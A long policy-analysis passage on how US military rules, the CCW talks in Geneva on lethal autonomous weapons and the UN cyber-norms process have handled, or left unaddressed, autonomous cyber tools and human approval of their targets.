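Horowitz gave the only official explanation, on a call with reporters the day the new version took effect. According to DefenseScoop, he said other policies already governed cyber systems, so the department had not thought a cyber requirement in the directive "necessary at this time".

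This is stronger evidence about the 2023 decision than any available for 2012, because Horowitz was the responsible official and was explaining a decision his department had just made. But he was defending a new policy to the press in a few sentences, so he may not have given every reason. He did not say whether anyone had proposed including cyber, or whether officials had checked that the other policies dealt with autonomy. The words "at this time" suggest that the department was not permanently ruling out a cyber requirement.

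The Pentagon probably also left cyber out partly because the rewrite had limited aims. Before it began, Horowitz had called the directive's basic approach sound, as CSIS reported, and had suggested that major changes were unlikely. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* quotes him calling the finished changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He attributed the timing to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The new text came out in January 2023, two months after the old one turned ten. If officials were already late, they had another reason to avoid a long argument about cyber, although none of them has said so.

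Horowitz also wanted to clear up confusion about the directive. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), he said one aim was a common understanding of it inside and outside the Pentagon. He later explained that campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. He also cited the war in Ukraine, which had shown how useful AI-enabled weapons could be when jamming cuts off remotely piloted ones. Neither reason has much to do with hacking tools. Bringing cyber under the directive would have greatly extended the policy when officials were mostly trying to explain the existing one.

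Pentagon officials also had little experience to build on, even with the physical weapons the directive was meant for. In 2019, seven years after the directive came out, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through senior review, its most demanding procedure.

The rewrite would also have made it harder to add cyber tools, because it added a rule that substantially changed weapons must be reviewed again. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text, singles out this rule as particularly consequential. Officials may have considered how it would affect hacking tools, but there is no testimony that they did.

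Scharre comments on many of the changes but not on the cyber exclusion or its new wording. He had said he would discuss only the most significant changes, so the omission suggests that he did not consider the new wording important. It does not show whether he thought the exclusion should stay.

Horowitz returned to the directive in June 2026, after the White House ordered another update. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he and Nguyen wrote that officials and experts had already expected an update and that it made sense given how fast the technology was changing. They did not discuss cyber tools. Nor has Horowitz identified, in any of these accounts, the other policies that made a cyber requirement unnecessary in 2023.

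## The US rules that apply to autonomous cyber tools instead

Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that other policies already governed cyber systems, but at the time the public could not read two of the policies he most likely meant. President Trump's 2018 memorandum on approving cyber operations was classified, and the Pentagon had restricted access to its 2022 instruction on testing cyber tools. The Pentagon published a new version of the testing instruction in July 2026, so outsiders can now check part of his claim.

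### Who approves an operation

PPD-20, President Obama's 2012 policy on cyber operations, was secret until Snowden leaked it and the *Guardian* published it in 2013. It required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. But if an attack was under way or imminent and there was no time to get that approval, the defense secretary or another department head could respond in self-defense, within limits on scale and duration.

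President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. According to the Potomac Officers Club's *Biden Administration Reviewing Trump-Era Cyber Memorandum*, NSPM-13 removed the need for presidential approval of offensive and defensive operations outside American networks. A law firm's analysis, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, describes it as delegating authority so that Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, could act faster. Neither description mentions autonomy, and outsiders cannot tell which operations still need the president's approval.

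Lawfare reports that the administration plans to update NSPM-13, and Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cites sources who expected the same. No successor appears to be public as of early December 2026.

A newer approval process, run by law enforcement rather than the Pentagon, is easier to examine. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum the president signed on 12 August, sets up a programme in which vetted companies help the government hack foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before it begins. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If a company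 discovers that an operation has exceeded its approved limits, for instance by hitting an American's computer, the company must stop and report this immediately.

It is less clear who will carry out the operations. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) says the companies might run them themselves or only prepare them for federal staff.

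### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress passed two notification laws in 2017, which are now sections 395 and 396 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces.

Section 395 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. An operation counts as sensitive if it targets a foreign country or terrorist organisation with which the United States is not openly at war and carries certain risks, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The section covers defensive as well as offensive operations, so it could apply to an autonomous cyber response. But a response aimed at an ordinary criminal gang might not qualify, even if it disabled a bystander's server by mistake.

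Section 396 covers cyber tools meant for use as weapons. Every quarter, the Pentagon must give the committees the combined results of its legal reviews of these tools, and it must report each use of one as a weapon within 48 hours. Both sections exempt covert action, which falls under other reporting rules.

These laws let Congress learn about an operation soon after it happens. They do not require the Pentagon to say whether a person or a program chose the target, so the committees might not learn that a tool was autonomous even if they received every notice on time.

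### The law of war and legal reviews

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, has a chapter on cyber operations. If a cyber operation amounts to an attack, the usual rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply. Under the manual, a brief disruption of internet service is not an attack, but the armed forces still may not direct one at civilians unless it is militarily necessary. Under a separate Pentagon directive, they must also follow the basic principles of the law of war in operations outside armed conflict.

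The manual's discussion of autonomous weapons places these legal duties on people, not on the weapons. By the same reasoning, a commander who switches on autonomous software must expect it to stay within the law. The manual does not specify how much the commander has to know about the software's likely targets.

The manual also applies the weapons legal review to weapons that use cyber capabilities. It says some cyber capabilities are not weapons, and lets the armed services decide which ones need a review. The Air Force's 2011 rule covered software meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy an enemy's systems, but not software meant only to get into them and copy data. Under that rule, lawyers would have reviewed a tool that disables a foreign server but not one that only collects data from it, even if both needed the same privileges on the machine.

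Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. The manual gives a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems as an example of a forbidden cyber weapon. A tool that disables servers only on a fixed list of military networks would probably pass, no matter how little its operators supervised it, because the review does not apply the directive's standard of human judgment.

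### The testing instruction

*Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), Instruction 3600.03 from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), took effect on 15 July. It applies to cyberspace effects and enabling capabilities (CEEC) developed for use under the military's Title 10 authorities. Effects capabilities disrupt, degrade or destroy something. Enabling capabilities get operators into a network or gather what they need for a later attack.

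It covers any code "employing decision logic to cause an attack effect", with or without AI. Software that picks a server and disables it therefore needs testing, even if it follows a few hand-written rules. The instruction also describes CEEC as "including cyber weapons", so the department accepts that some of its cyber tools are weapons.

The Department of War lists more than 20 matters for testers to consider, and several are directly relevant to autonomy. Testers assess collateral damage, including disruption to untargeted civilian infrastructure and data, both on enemy networks and in "gray space". Gray space is everything that is neither protected by the United States and its partners nor controlled by an adversary, so it would include a bystander's computer that attackers were using as a relay. Testers also assess "co-optability", or how easily somebody else could take over the tool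 and reuse it.

Before testing, the responsible service must also identify ways the tool might interact with critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems. It uses the results to set strict boundaries for the tests, but the instruction does not extend those boundaries to later operations. Evaluators must be able to work independently, record the conditions in which the tool would fail, and keep assessing it once it is in use.

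These requirements are close to the directive's, but the services have more freedom in applying them. If the owner of a target computer fixes a flaw and the developers switch to a new exploit, the developers review the change and recommend whether to retest, and an official in their own service decides. Constant updates are much easier under this process than under the directive, which requires every change to be checked. The services can also adapt the list of tests to the tool or the urgency of the operation, as long as they record their reasons.

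Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run military operations in a region or field, can waive some of the tests in an emergency. The commander of Cyber Command decides on waivers for operations under that command's authority. A commander can use the standard form to request a waiver with no end date, but the service must still complete the skipped tests later.

The instruction does not apply to the National Security Agency's signals-intelligence tools, to unmodified, publicly available software, or to techniques that rely on functions already installed on the target. The last two exclusions could matter for AI agents. If operators gave an unmodified commercial model access to a network's own administrative tools and told it to shut the network down, the model and the technique might both be exempt. Any script written to direct the attack would probably still need testing.

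The 2022 version was a year old when Horowitz spoke, so it may have been one of the policies he meant. Its text is not public, but if it resembled the current instruction, he was right that the Pentagon already had rules for testing cyber tools. However, the current instruction has no standard for how much a tool may decide by itself.

### AI principles and the loss of NSM-25

The Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020 apply to its use of AI in general, so they cover AI-driven hacking tools even though the autonomous weapons rules exclude cyber operations. One principle, which the Department of Defense calls "governable", requires that AI be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves. This principle is useful but general, and it does not cover simpler software that acts alone without AI. It may also be hard to meet if a program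 is running on a foreign computer and has lost contact with its operator.

For about a year and a half, some autonomous cyber tools fell under a more specific public policy, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The uses of AI it presumed to be "high-impact" included malicious software designed to let AI, without human oversight, rewrite code in risky ways, spread by itself, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure.

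A simple program that switched off one server might not have met that description. But agencies also had to check every use of AI against a broader definition, which covered actions that could create significant risks to national security or international norms. An AI system that counterattacked a computer abroad would have had a good chance of meeting that definition.

An agency that wanted to use high-impact AI had to assess its risks and failure modes, test it in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have it evaluated by people who had not developed it. It had to train operators and guard against their trusting the system too much. It also had to make particular people accountable for the AI's actions and have a process for getting senior leaders' approval. Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start.

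According to AGORA's copy of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if meeting the requirement would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to tell the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses every year, and the defense secretary had to publish the number of waivers.

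NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the rescission almost certainly covers it, because the Biden White House had issued the framework to carry out part of NSM-25. The civil liberties group EPIC criticized the memorandum in general terms in the headline of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

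The rescission affected the rules for cyber tools more than those for drones. The framework had left AI in autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, which remained in force, but the framework itself had covered autonomous malware. The public rules no longer single out such malware for special precautions. The practical effect is hard to judge because agencies never had to publish which tools they had assessed.

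The White House ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems, due by early September, that follows the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. It also ordered standard methods, due by early October, for testing national security AI. The two documents could restore some of the lost requirements, but neither appears to be public.

### Approving an operation without approving autonomy

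Suppose officials approve an operation to shut down ten servers that a hostile group is renting. They know the targets and can weigh the likely harm. They may not need to ask whether a person or a program will do it, because the result should be much the same.

Then the group moves to an eleventh server. Whether the software may follow it depends on how much autonomy the software has, which the officials may never have discussed. For a physical weapon that selects its own targets, the directive usually requires senior officials to consider the weapon's autonomy before it is fielded, and a commander must still authorise each later use. The public rules for cyber tools require approval of operations, but none now requires approval of a tool's autonomy.

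This matters most for an autonomous cyber response, because nobody can list the targets before the attack. Officials would have to approve a class of targets in advance, such as any computer sending a certain kind of traffic. They would also be letting the software choose targets within that class, perhaps without asking how it behaves when an attacker deceives it or how quickly engineers could correct it.

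Even when every operation needs written approval, software may still choose the individual targets. In the programme for hacking criminal groups, the White House requires the directors to approve a "package". A package could list individual machines, but the memorandum's public text does not rule out one that names a group and leaves software to find its servers.

The table compares the directive's main duties with the nearest public rules for the Pentagon's own cyber tools.

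| Duty under the directive | Nearest public rule for cyber tools | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | The law of war makes people responsible, and the AI principles call for appropriate judgment and care | Partial: no rule on which decisions software may make |
| Realistic testing | Department of War testing instruction | Equivalent, though commanders can waive some tests |
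| Testing after changes | The same instruction leaves retesting to an official in each service | Partial |
| Legal review | Reviews of cyber tools that count as weapons | Equivalent for attack tools, but access tools may be exempt |
| Limits of time and area | No general limit | None in public |
| Breaking off, or asking an operator, when the limits cannot be met | The AI principles require a way to deactivate AI that misbehaves | Partial: it covers only AI, and the tool need not stop itself |
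| Senior approval before development and again before fielding | NSPM-13 covers operations, and the framework that called for senior approval of risky AI is gone | None in public |

### What outsiders cannot judge

Where the table lists no public rule, a secret one may exist. NSPM-13 could attach conditions to the use of autonomous tools, or Cyber Command could have its own limits on time, targets and spread. The Pentagon's detailed guidebook for testing CEEC is on a website that only authorised users can access. It may explain, for example, whether the test for "command and control" checks that an operator can stop a tool. The services also do not normally publish their legal reviews of particular cyber weapons.

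NSPM-11 and the August memorandum also provide for classified annexes. Intelligence agencies have their own authorities and tools, about which the public knows even less. American cyber tools may therefore have limits on their autonomy, but Horowitz's statement does not show that they do.

### What a cyber counterpart would have to add

A cyber version of the directive would need a rule on which actions software may take alone more than it would need rules on testing, which the July instruction already covers fairly well. A useful rule might require a person to approve any action against a computer whose owner or function the software cannot identify. Copying the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not achieve much, because it is vague even for drones.

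The policy would also need limits suited to networks. Besides listing permitted networks, it could cap the number of machines a tool may affect and forbid the tool to copy itself onto other machines. The tool would have to shut itself down when its permission expired, so that the time limit works even if the operator loses contact.

A senior official would then have to approve the tool's autonomy separately from any operation. Because hacking tools change often, the official could approve the tool's operating limits rather than each new version. Developers could replace an exploit after suitable tests, but would need new approval to add a class of targets or a more destructive effect.

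Covering every agency would be harder. The testing instruction applies only under the military's own authorities, so its rules might not apply to the same program if an intelligence agency used it. A Pentagon policy could cover the department's own agencies, including the National Security Agency, but only the White House could impose the same rules on the CIA and the Justice Department.

The Pentagon would have a good reason to keep some of this secret. If attackers knew that its software stopped at unfamiliar networks, they would route their attacks through those networks. That is a reason to hide the list of networks and the technical thresholds, but a much weaker reason to hide the general standard, the officials who approve exceptions, or the number of waivers they grant each year, which the 2024 framework would have made public.

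## How the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons set cyber aside

The Pentagon explicitly excluded cyber tools from its directive, but states in Geneva seem never to have decided to do the same. They were meeting under a treaty on conventional weapons, with mandates that covered only "lethal" systems. Every party had to accept the result, and most of the officials who followed the talks did not also follow cyber issues. States could still have discussed cyber operations, but someone would have had to push hard for it, and there is little sign that anyone did.

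### A treaty about conventional weapons

The CCW does not define a conventional weapon. In UN usage the term generally covers any weapon except weapons of mass destruction, which are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and anything comparably destructive. By that test, software that wrecks a power plant could be a conventional weapon. The parties have also applied the treaty to unusual technology before. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, which neither explode nor fire anything solid.

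A delegate who wanted rules for software would have had no precedent in the treaty, because all five of its protocols deal with physical things: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties adopted the newest protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

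The treaty's other, firmer limit is that it applies only in armed conflicts, and most cyber operations happen outside them. A government that let software strike back at an intruder in peacetime would therefore not break an ordinary CCW protocol, even one that explicitly covered software. A new protocol could have a wider scope, but only if the parties agreed to it.

### The word "lethal"

When the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in late 2016, they asked it to explore options on emerging technologies "in the area of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems) and to consider a working definition. The mandate for 2024 to 2026 kept the word "lethal" but went further. It called for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the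 Group's last session.

Vignard expected some delegates to think that cyberattacks fell outside the talks because hacking tools rarely kill anyone. She responded by citing Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site by making them spin out of control. Code that can break machines could conceivably kill the people beside them.

Other delegates objected to the word "lethal" for reasons unconnected with cyber. *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Brazil and Ireland called it highly unusual for humanitarian law and for the CCW. Brazil noted that the law also covers the destruction of civilian structures. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that lethality depends on how people use a weapon and is not a property of the weapon. Dropping the word would have removed an obstacle to including cyber operations. It stayed,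 although its critics later won a concession on damage to objects.

### Specialists and consensus

Who took part also affected what was discussed. The speakers on the 2017 panel about military effects included a French armaments brigadier, British and American lieutenant colonels and a Korean roboticist. The British officer doubted that a robot in a city battle could yet open a door, let alone tell a child from a fighter. In Acheson's summary of that panel and one on law and ethics, only Russia brought up software that attacks computers. This was one day in more than ten years of talks, but it fits Vignard's finding that the two fields had almost no people in common.

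The need for consensus also helped keep cyber out, because each extra subject gives some party another reason to block the text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, told delegates that "every word added is a possible bone of contention". He was urging them not to bring new ideas as early as January 2026, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026).

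He had good reason, because the Group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years, and in the final week delegates were still arguing over whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". A proposal on cyber would have needed its own definitions, so the subject could be kept out without any government vetoing it.

### Cyber as a danger to weapons

The talks did touch on cyber operations in 2016, when the parties noted that the "risks posed by cyber operations in relation to LAWS" needed further consideration. The phrase "in relation to" is vague enough to cover both an enemy hacking an autonomous weapon and a cyber operation that is itself autonomous.

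A discussion paper that the Group's chair wrote for the 2017 session asked whether delegates should picture autonomous systems as physical robots or as virtual machines, and whether anyone could make autonomous machines foolproof against hacking. Only the hacking question remained in later talks.

Vignard reported that industry experts thought the answer was clearly no, and she explained why autonomy makes the problem worse. A munition that loiters for a long time without a radio link gives an intruder more time to find a flaw, and its operators may not notice that anything is wrong. Every weapon of the same model may share the flaw. An enemy can also feed a weapon's sensors false data, without touching its software, so that it misclassifies what it detects.

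In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including cyber security against hacking and data spoofing, along with the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons. A state following this principle should consider whether an enemy could take over its drones, but the principle gives no guidance on software the state might use to take over the enemy's. The Pentagon's directive likewise covers defense against cyberattacks but not their use.

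Another of the principles repeats the legal duty to check the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. That duty is broad enough to include many cyber tools, but states already had it.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer mentions cyber, not even the earlier concern about hacking. One of its measures would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, but it does not cover an outsider who breaks in and changes them.

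### Who wanted cyber in or out

No state appears to have formally proposed including or excluding cyber tools by name. The closest thing to a debate was Russia's argument in 2017 that any criteria for autonomy or meaningful human control would probably also apply to other things, such as cyber weapons and human enhancement. Russia asked why supporters of a ban were being "selective".

Russia was arguing against a ban on autonomous weapons, not for rules on cyber weapons. In the same session, it said the problem with humanitarian law was poor compliance rather than too few rules. But its argument can also support regulating both kinds of weapon, if the case for human control applies equally to each. No other delegation seems to have made this point. Campaigners had little reason to, since it would have enlarged a proposal they were already struggling to get past Russia.

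The ICRC's working definition of autonomous weapons covers any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Vignard noted that this would not automatically exclude autonomous cyber operations, but it did not amount to a proposal to include them. Lawand told the 2017 session that the definition was a baseline for discussion and was not meant to identify the weapons that need regulating.

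The United States, on the other side, excludes cyber tools from its own directive. But that directive is national policy, and there is no sign that American diplomats asked the Group to copy the exclusion.

Vignard advised against merging the Geneva talks with the UN cyber talks because she thought cyber operations, unlike physical weapons, raised difficult questions about what counts as territory or an armed attack under the UN Charter. She also warned the CCW's parties that their conclusions about human control might have consequences, perhaps even legal ones, for autonomous cyber operations. If so, states could shape rules for cyber tools without having discussed those tools.

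### The rolling text and an attack on power plants

Suppose two states are at war, and one releases software into the other's networks to shut down power plants. The software searches for power plant control equipment that matches a description from its programmers, and disables any plant where it finds a match, without further human approval. How much of this would the Group's characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system cover?

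The December 2025 text opens with a phrase limiting the characterisation to the scope of the CCW. The drafters put the phrase in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. The software falls within that scope because the attack happens in wartime, but it would not if the same state used it during a peacetime crisis.

The word "functionally" in the phrase "a functionally integrated combination" was added in December, and it helps the software qualify. Mexico later explained that the parts of a system do not have to be physically joined. A cyber tool may have one component on a rented server, another inside the plant's office network and a third on the machine that controls the turbines. These components work as a unit even though they are not a single object. In September 2026, In den Bosch proposed replacing the phrase with parts "that operate together". He said this meant the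 same thing, and the software fits the new wording equally well.

The phrase **"one or more weapons and technological components"** is harder to apply to the power-plant software. In a Harpy, the warhead is the weapon, and the sensor and computer are the components. The software has no warhead and does its damage by sending commands to the plant's own machinery, which belongs to the victim. One could call the code that sends the harmful command the weapon and the code that searches and decides the components, or one could say that the software consists entirely of components and contains no weapon.

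The Group did not define "weapon", so both readings are possible. American officials would find it awkward to insist that code can never be a weapon, because the Pentagon's testing instruction refers to "cyber weapons", but they could still argue that it is not one under this treaty. Some of the measures the text lists under human control, such as keeping a weapon within "a defined perimeter", suggest that the drafters had physical machines in mind.

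The power-plant software seems to "identify, select, and engage a target." The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) uses the Harpy munition to show how people and machines share this work. People decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signals and set how close a match must be, and the munition does the rest. People and the power-plant software share the work in the same way. The software also carries the same risk of a false match, since a waterworks may use the same equipment as a power plant.

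The Group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, so a system now has to identify, select and engage targets by itself to meet the characterisation, rather than only select and engage them. Attackers often map a network before they strike. If analysts had already identified every plant's control system, and the software only chose which to hit and when, its owners could say that it did not identify anything. The Lieber Institute article raises the concern, about weapons in general, that a token human contribution to one function might take a system out of the characterisation. It recommends going back to "select and engage".

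### When people choose the target

Under the December text, a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if people set the parameters of its targets. During 2026 the Group added that a system does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets.

On 4 September, a few hours before the Group adopted its report, In den Bosch explained what this meant. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished, much as the Pentagon's directive does, between a particular formation that people have selected and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Software sent against four named power plants would therefore be excluded, much as a homing missile would, while software sent against any plant with a certain type of controller would be covered.

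Delegates also argued about weapons that lie dormant. Ireland pointed out that the longer a system operates, the less reliable its operators' original judgment about the target becomes. In response, In den Bosch proposed that the exclusion apply only if people had determined "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Singapore objected that nobody can know exactly when a torpedo will hit a moving ship. Britain, worried about mines and loitering munitions, suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead.

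Nobody in this exchange seems to have had malware in mind, but the exchange may matter more for malware than for torpedoes. An attacker can hide code in a specific power plant, set it to act when it detects certain conditions, and leave it there for a year. By the time the code acts, the plant may have begun supplying a hospital. The characterisation covers this code only if people have to determine the moment of attack as well as the target. Britain's wording would leave this open to dispute, because the attackers could say that they specified the circumstances when they wrote the trigger.

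### Damage without deaths

The December text includes the concession on "lethal", under which using a lethal autonomous weapon system in a way that kills nobody, "such as to damage or destroy objects", does not exclude it from the characterisation. This only keeps in systems that already qualify, and does not bring in everything that can damage an object. A missile that can kill people remains a lethal weapon when it hits an empty bridge. The concession does not settle whether software that can only harm machines was ever "lethal", even though its wording seems to fit the power-plant software. The drafters had just removed the text that defined the word.

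In September several delegations wanted the requirement stated explicitly. In den Bosch proposed the words "with lethal force". Panama, Cuba, Austria and Nigeria objected that this conflicted with the concession, and Panama asked how a weapon that severed someone's limb would be treated. Russia preferred "lethal consequences" or "lethal impact". China proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons".

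China's wording would have excluded almost every cyber tool, but In den Bosch rejected it, recalling that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun proved to be a superb anti-tank weapon. On 4 September he recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its design purpose or primary function. He added that this included "the manner of engagement", which suggests that the reference to lethal force, or something close to it, survived.

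Whether the software counts as capable of lethal force then depends on what it can do to a plant. If it can make a turbine spin until it flies apart, it can kill the workers nearby, and there is a decent case that it counts. The case is weak if it can only trip the circuit breakers, so that engineers have the plant running again by evening. A blackout may kill a patient on a ventilator, but few people would describe that as force. In den Bosch mentioned a definition from criminal law, which asks whether a reasonable person would expect death or serious injury to be the likely result. The definition covers an "action" as well as a weapon or physical force, so software might qualify. An ordinary blackout probably would not, because death or serious injury would not be the likely result.

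Russia's wording, "lethal consequences", would have covered the blackout more easily. This is odd, because Russia was among those asking for a reference to lethality and has resisted new rules throughout the talks.

A test of capability is also harder to apply to software than to a warhead. Engineers can measure the force of an explosive, but the effect of code depends largely on the machine it reaches. The same command might cause a harmless shutdown at one plant and disable the cooling at another.

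The software clearly meets the characterisation's criterion for autonomy, and might meet the one for lethality if it can do violent physical damage. The word "weapons" is most likely to exclude it, because a state that wants it excluded needs only to deny that code is a weapon under the CCW. Such a state could also use the final clause, which leaves the characterisation open to change, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

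France reminded the Group that humanitarian law still applies to systems outside the characterisation. It applies to the power-plant attack because the attack happens in a war. The December text had made the same point more broadly, applying the law "regardless of the technology used". In den Bosch removed the reference to technology later in the September session because some rules concern only particular weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. His reason was fair, but the phrase would have been useful to anyone hoping to extend the text to software.

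### The November 2026 mandate

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch described the agreed characterisation as "within the framework of the CCW", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and it wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

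On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the Review Conference, had already circulated a draft mandate that called for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

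The mandate became weaker over the last two days of the talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, then simply an instrument. Under the draft at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, states would still negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States are now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors about closed meetings, but the final wording supports the claim that the mandate was weakened.

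The parties therefore have not decided whether the instrument will be binding or whether it will prohibit anything. They also have not settled which systems it will cover, because the Group can still change the characterisation it agreed.

The agreed phrase does not rule out software, so a state could propose in 2027 that "weapons" includes code. Such a proposal is unlikely to succeed. The United States, which has twice excluded cyber tools from its own directive, would have to accept the change, as would Russia. The states that want a treaty have already given up the words "negotiate" and "protocol" to keep those two governments on board, and adding cyber would open a second dispute before the first is settled.

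Løvold argues that states serious about new rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, and its drafters would not have to limit it to "conventional" weapons. They might still limit it to "lethal" ones, as the General Assembly committee did in October when it called for "an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems".

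## Why the UN cyber talks did not take up autonomy

The limits that kept cyber operations out of the Geneva talks do not apply to the UN cyber talks. Delegates there can discuss peacetime as well as war, and they can discuss software that shuts down a server abroad without having to show that code is a weapon or that the operation is lethal. In more than twenty years, they have agreed on many things that states should not do to each other's computers, but none of those agreements covers whether a person has to make the decision to carry out an operation.

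### From closed expert groups to a permanent forum

The early expert groups had members from 15 to 25 governments and could issue a report only if everyone agreed. Their meetings were closed to everyone else, including other governments. According to Vignard, the first group, in 2004–2005, ended without a report, the next three each issued one, and the fifth could not agree on one in June 2017. The group that finished in 2015 wrote the eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour that are still central to the talks.

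A sixth group reported in 2021. By then Russia had won support for a parallel working group open to every UN member. A second such group ran from 2021 to July 2025, and its members agreed to replace it with the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026.

According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), the new forum works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold a plenary session and meetings of two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build expertise. In the fifth year they hold a review conference. The thematic groups can send recommendations to the plenary, but only the plenary can adopt them, and only by consensus.

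### What the eleven norms cover

None of the norms mentions human approval or autonomous action. Under some of them, states should cooperate, for instance by reporting software flaws, exchanging information about criminals and terrorists, and answering requests for help when another country's critical infrastructure is under attack. Under others, states should not harm each other's computer emergency teams or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

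One norm asks states not to conduct cyber activity that breaches international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use. Suppose a ministry's software shuts down a foreign server by itself, and the server turns out to run a city's water pumps. The ministry could argue that nobody intended to affect the pumps, because the software picked the server from a pattern of traffic. The city could reply that the ministry intended to disable whatever server the software found, or that "intentionally" applies only to damage, not impairment. The drafters had little reason to settle this dispute if they were thinking of people who choose their own targets. EU Cyber Direct similarly thinks that AI in general is introducing "forms of autonomy that strain norms written for human-directed conduct".

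The norm that comes closest to governing how a state decides covers what to do after an incident. Under it, states should consider all relevant information, including the extent of the consequences and the difficulty of working out who was responsible. The EU explained in July 2026 how it does this, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on norms. National cyber agencies, Europol and several EU bodies pool what they know, and the 27 member states can then choose a proportionate response.

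Software that counterattacks within a second could not do anything like this. But the EU's examples were diplomatic responses, such as publicly naming the attacker, and the norm does not require a person to weigh the information.

The norms are also not meant to limit or prohibit otherwise lawful action, as states reaffirmed in the working group's last report, the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). A government that believes its counterattacks are lawful can therefore let software launch them and still claim to follow all eleven norms.

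### AI as a threat from others

The 2025 report has one paragraph on AI and other new technologies. In it, states noted that AI could create vulnerabilities and ways to fix them, that large language models had made malicious activity easier, and that AI systems and their training data need protection. The paragraph does not cover how much a state may let its own AI do unsupervised. The only recommendation in that chapter is that states keep discussing threats and how to cooperate against them.

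The working group did not take up autonomy partly because it was already well into its term when AI adoption sped up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a change that UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) lists as part of the background to the talks. The group's mandate covered "existing and potential threats", and it did discuss AI as one of them, so EU Cyber Direct's statement that it had no mandate to address AI is a little too strong. But a mandate to discuss threats encourages delegates to talk about what others might do with AI.

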